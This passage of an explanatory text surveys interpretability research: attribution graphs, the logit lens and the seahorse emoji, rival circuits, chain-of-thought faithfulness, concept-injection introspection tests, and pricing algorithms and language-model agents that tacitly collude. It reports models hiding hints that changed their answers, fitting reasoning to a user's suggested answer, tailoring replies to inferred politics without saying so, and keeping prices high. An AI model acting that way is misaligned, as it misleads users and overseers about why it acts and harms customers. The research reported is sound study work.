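Before the errors are added back, the replacement model is a rather poor copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of these prompts. Its average error in reconstructing the activations was about 11.5%. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

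The error nodes make the final numbers match but leave part of the cause unexplained. In an extreme case, Claude refused a malware request that had scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

Graphs also become less complete when they are cut down to a size people can read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no important input came from errors or removed nodes. The default settings cut the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70. With 27 nodes, the score was 0.58.

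Holding the attention pattern fixed removes another part of the explanation. When a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that it wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The graph omits the interesting step, how the second "Aunt" led the model back to the word after the first one, because that step happens in the attention pattern. Similarly, when Claude chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model had identified B as correct.

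Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead finds the signals that cause attention in a single run of the original model. Its method needs no replacement model, which avoids the risk that the replacement works differently from the original.

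An output can also depend on features that stayed inactive. Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names normally suppress them. To explain why it invented a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The standard graph shows only active features, and tens of millions of others are inactive. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They already needed a good guess about the cause to choose that comparison.

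The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes. The figure depends on the researchers' own judgement of what is satisfying, and later methods may do better, but a developer investigating a single strange reply with these graphs could not count on finding an explanation.

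### Why models cannot print a seahorse emoji

In 2025, people noticed that many language models asserted that there was a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, and then failed to produce it. A typical model printed a tropical fish or a horse, wrote that this was wrong, and tried again, sometimes printing a long series of sea creatures.

Theia Vogel investigated this in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) with a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds something to a running list of numbers, *h*, at every position. After the last layer, the model compares *h* with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product:

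score of token i = u_i · h

The logit lens makes the same calculation with *h* from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. When *interpreting GPT* introduced the technique on GPT-2, it showed that the model's guesses about the next token became more refined from one layer to the next.

*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found what looked like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" in the late layers. A model should prepare to print an emoji this way. For a fish, the combination of "fish" and "emoji" matches the stored numbers for the fish emoji, and the model prints it.

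Some invented numbers show how a model can output the wrong emoji for a seahorse. Suppose *h* has two entries, one for seahorses and one for emoji, and both are 1. A seahorse emoji would have the stored numbers (1, 1) and score 2, but no such token exists. The plain word "seahorse" has (1, 0) and scores 1. The tropical fish emoji has (0.6, 1), because fish and seahorses appear in similar contexts, and scores 1.6, so the model outputs the fish. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang.

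The final step only ranks the tokens that exist, so the fish can receive a high probability even if it is a poor match. Once the fish is in the text, the model can recognise the mistake and write a correction, but the next attempt has the same problem. This explains the long series of sea creatures without assuming that the model is distressed.

A model makes an ordinary factual error when it generates the claim that a seahorse emoji exists. If it had learned that there was no such emoji, it could generate the correct answer with the vocabulary it already has. So Spicker's argument that the model's knowledge of the world is correct, and that only its output vocabulary falls short, can't be quite right. The logit lens helps explain why the model prints a fish in place of the emoji, but not why it generates the false claim.

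For the first, Vogel offers two possibilities, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025). Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training text may contain their claims. Or models and people may both generalize from the many other sea animals that have an emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018. One could distinguish the two explanations by training a model on text that never mentions a seahorse emoji and asking it the same question.

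The evidence for the second part is also incomplete. The logit lens shows that "seahorse" and "emoji" can be read from a layer, but later layers might not use this information, or might suppress it. Oliver's Notes describes readability as the weakest of several claims one could make about a layer. A stronger test would replace the seahorse part of *h* with the corresponding part for another animal, such as a dolphin, and check that the model then prints a dolphin. The explanation is convincing mainly because it accounts for the kinds of mistake that models make and follows from how the final step works.

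The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, because training fits the stored token numbers to *h* as it is after the last layer. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a possible correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens multiplies *h* by a table of how strongly the final layer responds to small changes in the earlier one, then applies the usual final steps. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the plain logit lens in every test on that small, old model. Both results may be right for their own models. There are now many variants of the lens, which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges in a family tree, and developers who use different variants may read different things from the same layer.

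### When more than one mechanism fits

Better tools would reduce many of these errors but might not produce a single correct explanation, because several mechanisms can account equally well for the same behaviour.

Consider a network that receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and must say whether exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. Two neurons can compute it by looking for a difference in either direction:

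ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Two other neurons can compute it by counting the ones and correcting the total when there are two:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

Both formulas give 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Now suppose that one network contains all four neurons, averages the two results, and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.25. If a researcher removes either pair, the average becomes 0.5 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same, so every answer is still correct. One researcher could therefore report that the network compares its inputs and another that it counts them, and each would have a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly.

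Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical functions like this one and listed every candidate explanation that met the usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted.

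Further experiments can rule out some candidates. In the example above, measuring the average before the final yes or no would show that both pairs contribute, so the best explanation would include both. A developer who checks only whether a circuit gives the right answers would miss this. The tests by Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks, so they don't show how many rival explanations a large language model has, but a network with billions of weights probably has at least as many.

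Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because they describe the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might reach the same activations by a different mechanism than the original model. In one case, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid any such loop in the original model.

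### Finding the smallest circuit

It is hard to choose between explanations by finding the smallest circuit that produces the behaviour, because there are so many circuits to check.

If a network has *n* components, each can be in or out of the circuit, so there are 2^n possible circuits. Even the graph with 55 nodes has about 3.6 × 10^16 possible circuits. A computer that tested a million per second would need more than a thousand years to test them all. A real model has many more components, so a useful method has to avoid checking every circuit.

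In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in networks made of simple layers of neurons. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in a reasonable time as the networks grow. Several remain intractable even if the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

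These proofs concern the worst case. Training may produce networks that are much easier to analyse than the hardest possible ones, and current methods do find small circuits that work. But developers generally can't guarantee that no smaller circuit exists. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less demanding searches are tractable and still useful, so part of the difficulty comes from insisting on the smallest circuit.

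### Is a partial explanation enough?

Many researchers would reply that nobody needs a complete explanation. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because researchers in both fields investigate mechanisms that nobody deliberately programmed. Doctors can use a drug successfully without knowing every reaction in the body. Similarly, a developer who wants to stop a model from doing something may need to find only one cause they can change.

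The evidence supports this reply for some purposes. In the Dallas experiment and in OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature, researchers understood only part of a model's computation but still changed its behaviour in the way they expected. A developer can also use the explanation of the seahorse failure to predict that a model will print a substitute for any other emoji it wrongly treats as real.

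Partial explanations are less reliable for predicting the effects of a new change. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed individual features, the graphs' estimates of the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects (1 would mean a perfect ordering). Researchers can use estimates this accurate to choose which experiment to try next. But when the team compared the version of the replacement model behind the graphs with the original model, the effects of a change were reasonably similar one layer later and increasingly different in later layers. Most of the successful checks also changed whole groups of features, often at whichever layer had the largest effect, so they confirm only the rough outline of a mechanism.

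A partial explanation does not rule out other causes. A graph may show that a refusal came partly from a feature for harmful requests, but the customer's name or nationality could still have had an influence through the attention pattern, an inactive feature or an error node. Changing a suspected cause in the prompt and comparing many replies is often a better way to rule it out.

The methods also work worst on inputs unlike those used to train them. For example, the scrambled request for malware was spelled so unusually that the transcoder could hardly describe it. Unusual inputs are more likely to produce outputs that nobody foresaw, so a method that explains a quarter of ordinary prompts may explain a smaller share of the replies that developers most want to understand.

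## Can a model explain its own output?

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will usually produce a clear and sensible reason. Asking requires no access to the weights or training data, so it would be by far the easiest way to explain a strange reply if the reasons were reliable.

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it got 95 for 36 + 59 with their attribution graph for the sum. According to this explanation, the model added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph instead shows one path that gives the rough size of the sum and another that gives its last digit.

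The graph contains no step for carrying the 1, although that is a correct method and the one most people would describe. It captures only part of the computation, so it could have missed a carry, but the two paths account for the answer without one. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process. Its explanation therefore may not describe how it reached the answer.

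### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and the steps should be sound. A faithful explanation need not list every operation in the network.

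They illustrate this with a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30. Suppose a model writes that the third side is 16, but later uses 13 and gets 30. The answer is right, but it can't have come from the step the model wrote down. Now suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line. A reader would blame the model's arithmetic, although the error came from the prompt.

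The timing of a model's explanation also matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation requested after the answer comes from a separate computation, which starts from the finished answer and may never use the activity that led to it. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, can help cause that answer, because every later token depends on the text before it.

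Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the root of 64. Another problem required multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. The user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got that number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit. In the square-root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

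### Planting a hint

Most evidence on chains of thought comes from a simpler experiment that needs no access to a model's internals. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the next question too, and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong. They never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues.

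In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their results and adapts their method to 12 models with public weights. Young's version works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
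3. The hint counts as having influenced the model only if the answer changes to the option in the hint.
4. For those cases, a judge model reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

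Young's figures are higher, averaging 69.7% and ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests the increase came from more explicit hints, a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and possibly changes to the model since the earlier test.

The choice of judge makes a large difference even when the replies are identical. Young scored every reply twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models:

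| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data with the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
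| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any reply with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Sonnet 4 had to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A reply can mention the professor's opinion and then present an argument as though the opinion made no difference.

Some of the chains of thought that omit the hint may be faithful, because answers can also change by chance between runs, even at a temperature of zero. A faithful chain of thought would not attribute such a change to the hint. In Young's weakest manipulation, which only moved the target option to position A, 186 of 5,976 answers changed to the target. If chance produced that many changes for every hint, the lowest rate in the table would rise from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still leave many real omissions.

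Users often see only the final answer, which is a worse guide to what influenced the model than its reasoning is. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of the 10,506 replies influenced by a hint mentioned it in the reasoning but not in the answer, and 11.8% mentioned it in neither. One of the models Young tested, GPT-OSS-120B, used words connected with the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers.

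In ordinary use, influences are rarely as obvious as a professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a user wanted help with a county vote on resettling refugees, and the model also received signs of the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

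The researchers counted how often a model's chain of thought recorded a decision to take the user's side when its answer did so. They included only cases where the same model took no side without signs of the user's preference. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated, and less often when it came from a tool than from a message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for an OLMo model. Misreading the preference is unlikely to be the reason, because the 11 models that took a separate test identified it correctly more than 80% of the time. An agent that reads someone's email could therefore tailor its answers to that person without its reasoning showing this.

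Both of these 2026 studies tested only models with public weights, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial models.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They took cases where one of three small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, replaced the chain of thought with three dots, and had the model answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, which means the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

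They also generated 128 replies to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of several hint-following replies would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability for 16 replies was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra replies hardly raised the probability when the hint was in hidden data or consisted of black squares marking an option.

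This is good evidence that chains of thought are more than decoration. It is less useful for explaining a particular reply, because the hint changed the answer but the reply does not mention it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical cause. Reading many replies to the same prompt may still reveal a cause that one reply leaves out.

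### Inserting a concept

Hint experiments test what a model writes about its prompt, but they can't show whether it has any access to its own internal activity. Lindsey (2026) investigated this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the activity directly.

Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on prompts about other words. The difference is a steering vector for bread, similar to the one for cats in the work on subliminal learning. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could insert "thoughts" into its activity, added a vector in some trials, and asked whether it detected an inserted thought. To succeed, the model had to report a thought before writing the word, and name it correctly. If it had written the word first, it could have noticed that the word was odd and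 inferred that a thought had been inserted.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the inserted concept in about 20% of trials when the insertion was made at the layer and strength that worked best. The ordinary released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Many failures were plain denials, but after one insertion of "ocean" the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

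To test whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not answer yes any more often. Random vectors worked less well, and the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials at a much greater strength. The explanation at the start also mattered. When Lindsey omitted it and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

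In another test, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, the model more often said the word was intentional and gave a reason for it. Adding a vector for a different word, or adding the vector for "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model's claim about intention therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text. The reason it gave was still made up, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the vector.

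### Detecting that something is odd

Later experiments suggest that models detect that something is wrong more reliably than they identify what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the insertion test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an insertion in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of cases.

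Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account of how people explain their own behaviour. As Lederman and Mahowald read it, people can detect that something unusual has happened in their minds, but then make up an explanation of what it was. The comparison is about the pattern of errors and does not show that the mechanism is the same.

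Even when a model seems to detect an inserted concept, it may only be detecting that its state is unusual, whatever the cause. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials without an insertion, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported these as insertions too. They still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart when "manipulation of the text" was offered as a third possible answer. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used.

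Training also affects whether a model reports what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in the open model Gemma 3 to two sets of features. One set produces the answer "no" by default, and an earlier set suppresses it when something disturbs the model's activity. Largely separate mechanisms identify the inserted concept. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The model had evidently been detecting many insertions without reporting them.

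*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for an inserted pain state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the activity where the answer formed. The model could also learn to name the state without error, but it hardly ever reported it more often than in matched control trials. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent.

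### What a self-report is evidence for

Models may do better at describing their lasting tendencies than the cause of a single reply. In work discussed by Lindsey and by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model's habits rather than from observing a decision as it happens. A model relying on such knowledge could describe its habits correctly but still be wrong about why it gave a particular reply.

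Some self-reports make predictions that anyone can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models did much better, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. A successful edit identifies something the answer depends on, but a model can produce one without introspection. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a positive film review, for instance, would probably change how any competent model labels it.

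A model's account of its own output is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. A hint mentioned in a chain of thought is a useful lead, which an investigator can test by comparing many replies with and without the hint. A hint may also have decided the answer without being mentioned. Some accounts are harder to check. Rewording the prompt would not directly show whether Claude carried the 1 when adding, so the researchers had to look inside the network. A model that attributes a habit to its training has no record of that training, so confirming the explanation requires the data and the reward signals.

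## How can two systems that each work as designed produce a result neither would alone?

When two automatic systems respond to each other, each one's output becomes part of the other's next input. A rule that gives sensible results in a steady environment can give absurd ones in this feedback loop. Someone who inspects either system alone may find nothing wrong.

### The $23 million book about flies

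In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes watching the prices rise every day until he found the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook starts a round at price *p*, it ends the round at

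1.270589 × 0.9983 × p ≈ 1.268p

The price therefore grows by about 27% per round, and after *n* rounds it is 1.268^n times the starting price. At one round a day, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after about 52 days.

Both rules make some business sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have a copy and hoped its excellent ratings would attract a buyer anyway. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. If the other seller's price had been fixed, either rule would have changed the price once and stopped.

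The product of the two multipliers determined whether the prices rose or fell. If it had been below one, they would have fallen every round until they reached whatever minimum the sellers allowed. At exactly one, they would have stayed where they were. It was above one, so they kept rising, and neither seller had set an upper limit.

Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price.

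Both programs followed fixed rules that people had chosen, and neither learned anything, so an outsider with only a web browser could explain the result completely.

### Two driverless cars

In November 2007, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars on a former air base in California. About four and a half hours in, MIT's car Talos and Cornell's car Skynet collided at low speed. Both finished the race, and the two teams compared their logs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

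Skynet reached a junction first. A sensor error made an obstacle seem to be in its lane, so it braked, reversed and stopped. Talos came up from behind and began to pass it on the left.

Talos's software divided objects into static and moving ones, and predicted paths only for the moving ones. Walls and parked cars can seem to move slowly as a car's sensors pass them, so MIT's engineers had set the threshold for a moving object at 3 metres per second. Skynet set off again at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos's software treated it as static, like a concrete barrier, and steered close in front of it. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the boundaries it had calculated for Skynet's lane.

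According to Fletcher and colleagues, Talos would have passed safely if Skynet had stayed still, and would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold. They attribute the crash to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicles".

Neither car worked exactly as designed. Skynet stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, and Talos pulled alongside instead of queuing only because a mapping bug had made the lane three metres too wide. But these faults only brought the cars together. Both cars were carrying out routine manoeuvres. Skynet ran its recovery procedure for blocked paths ten times during the six-hour race, and Talos drove around static objects all day. The collision also required each car's software to be wrong about what the other car would do.

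Talos had already hit another robot, Caroline, earlier that day, also after treating a slowly advancing car as a static object. The failure could therefore recur, but a test course with only parked cars and fast traffic would not have exposed it. Human drivers avoid this mistake by assuming that a stopped car might move. When DARPA's staff paused Skynet earlier in the race, the driver of one official car mounted the kerb rather than cross in front of it, although there was enough room on the road.

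### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Sellers' programs can also learn their pricing rules from experience. Economists have found that such programs often keep prices above the competitive level without being programmed to do so. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, even when there is no agreement of the kind competition law usually requires to find collusion.

Most of the experiments use a simulated market. In the version with four sellers that Lee (2026) uses in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each unit costs 1 to make. Customers divide among the sellers according to the same formula that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. Each product's score is 2 minus its price, buying nothing has a score of 0, and the temperature is 0.25. This gives the following profits per round:

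| Prices | Profit |
| --- | --- |
| All four sellers charge 1.33 | 0.08 each |
| All four charge 2.05 | 0.20 each |
| One charges 1.50 and the others 2.05 | 0.34 for the cheapest, 0.08 for each of the others |

At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning all four firms would charge 2.05. A seller who undercuts this higher price gains 0.14 for one round. If the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, the seller earns 0.12 less in each later round, so two rounds of retaliation wipe out the gain. High prices can therefore last if sellers care about future profits and expect price cuts to be punished.

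In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues made two learning programs the sellers in a market of this kind. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation and revises it after every round. They could communicate only through their prices, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the higher level.

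Economists disagree about how to interpret this. Lee recounts that some argue such prices can result from too little experimentation. A program that stops trying lower prices too early may never learn that undercutting is profitable, so its price stays high because of incomplete learning rather than any threat of retaliation.

A more practical objection is how long training takes. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested several standard learning programs in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle on a price, and most settled near cost. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. A shop could train its program in a simulation first, but real rivals and customers may behave differently.

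### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices from written instructions, without this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave each of two GPT-4 agents a firm to run for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer program.

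The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. The second stated that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The sales information in the second version does not explain the difference, because agents given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

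Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, the average price rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers also deleted the agent's other notes, which may have had some effect, but deletion alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the plans affected prices than the agents' written reasons alone.

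Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2. They note that a cautious merchant might ask the model in advance whether using it would lead to collusion. When the researchers asked GPT-4 this, it answered no.

Different models behave very differently in the same market. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four developers and set up markets with four sellers. The sellers all ran the same model, split evenly between two models, or each ran a different one. This gave eleven kinds of market, each run 20 times for 200 rounds. In the table, 0% means the competitive profit and 100% means the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if there were almost no price changes in its last 50 rounds.

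| Sellers | Share of the possible extra profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

In most runs, the GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because they competed. Their written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last, in a looser version of the Amazon loop.

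Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed there. Each earned less than half the competitive profit but described the situation in its notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

None of the apparent increases or decreases in collusion from mixing models remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of mixtures tested. The evidence for differences between markets with only one kind of model is much stronger.

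After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. This casts some doubt on the idea that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. Once these markets had settled, high prices may have lasted largely because most sellers didn't change their prices.

The software around a model can determine whether it colludes. Bichler and colleagues found that agents which set one price every round, after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices, could keep prices high even in the market where the cheapest seller gets all the sales. Other agents saw only a summary of past results, and every 25 rounds they gave the program a set of probabilities for drawing prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards cost. Checking only the model and its instructions would therefore not be enough to tell whether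 it will collude.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Most of these markets are much simpler than real ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues made the sellers less alike and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
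| One patient agent and one that considers only short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, with 32 billion and 14 billion weights | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An agent that ignores future profits is not deterred by the threat of retaliation, and one that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot easily tell when to retaliate. Sellers often differ in these ways in practice, so the experiments with identical sellers probably overstate the danger. But no fixed number of sellers makes a market safe, since Lee's four Claude agents came close to monopoly profits. A difference in model size also did little to lower prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

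Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lee describes a study by Assad and colleagues of places in Germany with only two competing petrol stations. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the increase came from the interaction between the programs, although it does not show whether they had learned to retaliate or were following simpler rules.

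### Conversations that drift to the same place

Two language models in conversation also form a loop, because each model's reply becomes part of the other's prompt. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they kept ending up in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the pattern, in more than 90% of conversations the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary.

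An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends to approach from many starting points. To look for attractors in more ordinary conversations, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Sometimes a model debated a copy of itself and sometimes a different model. They measured where each debate ended as follows:

1. A separate network converts every reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content get similar lists.
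2. They subtract the average list for the topic, because otherwise the subject of the debate would dominate the comparison.
3. The list for a model's final reply is its endpoint. Let *s*_A be model A's endpoint after debating itself, *s*_B the same for model B, and *m* model A's endpoint after debating B.
4. They calculate how far A has moved along the line from its own usual endpoint to B's:

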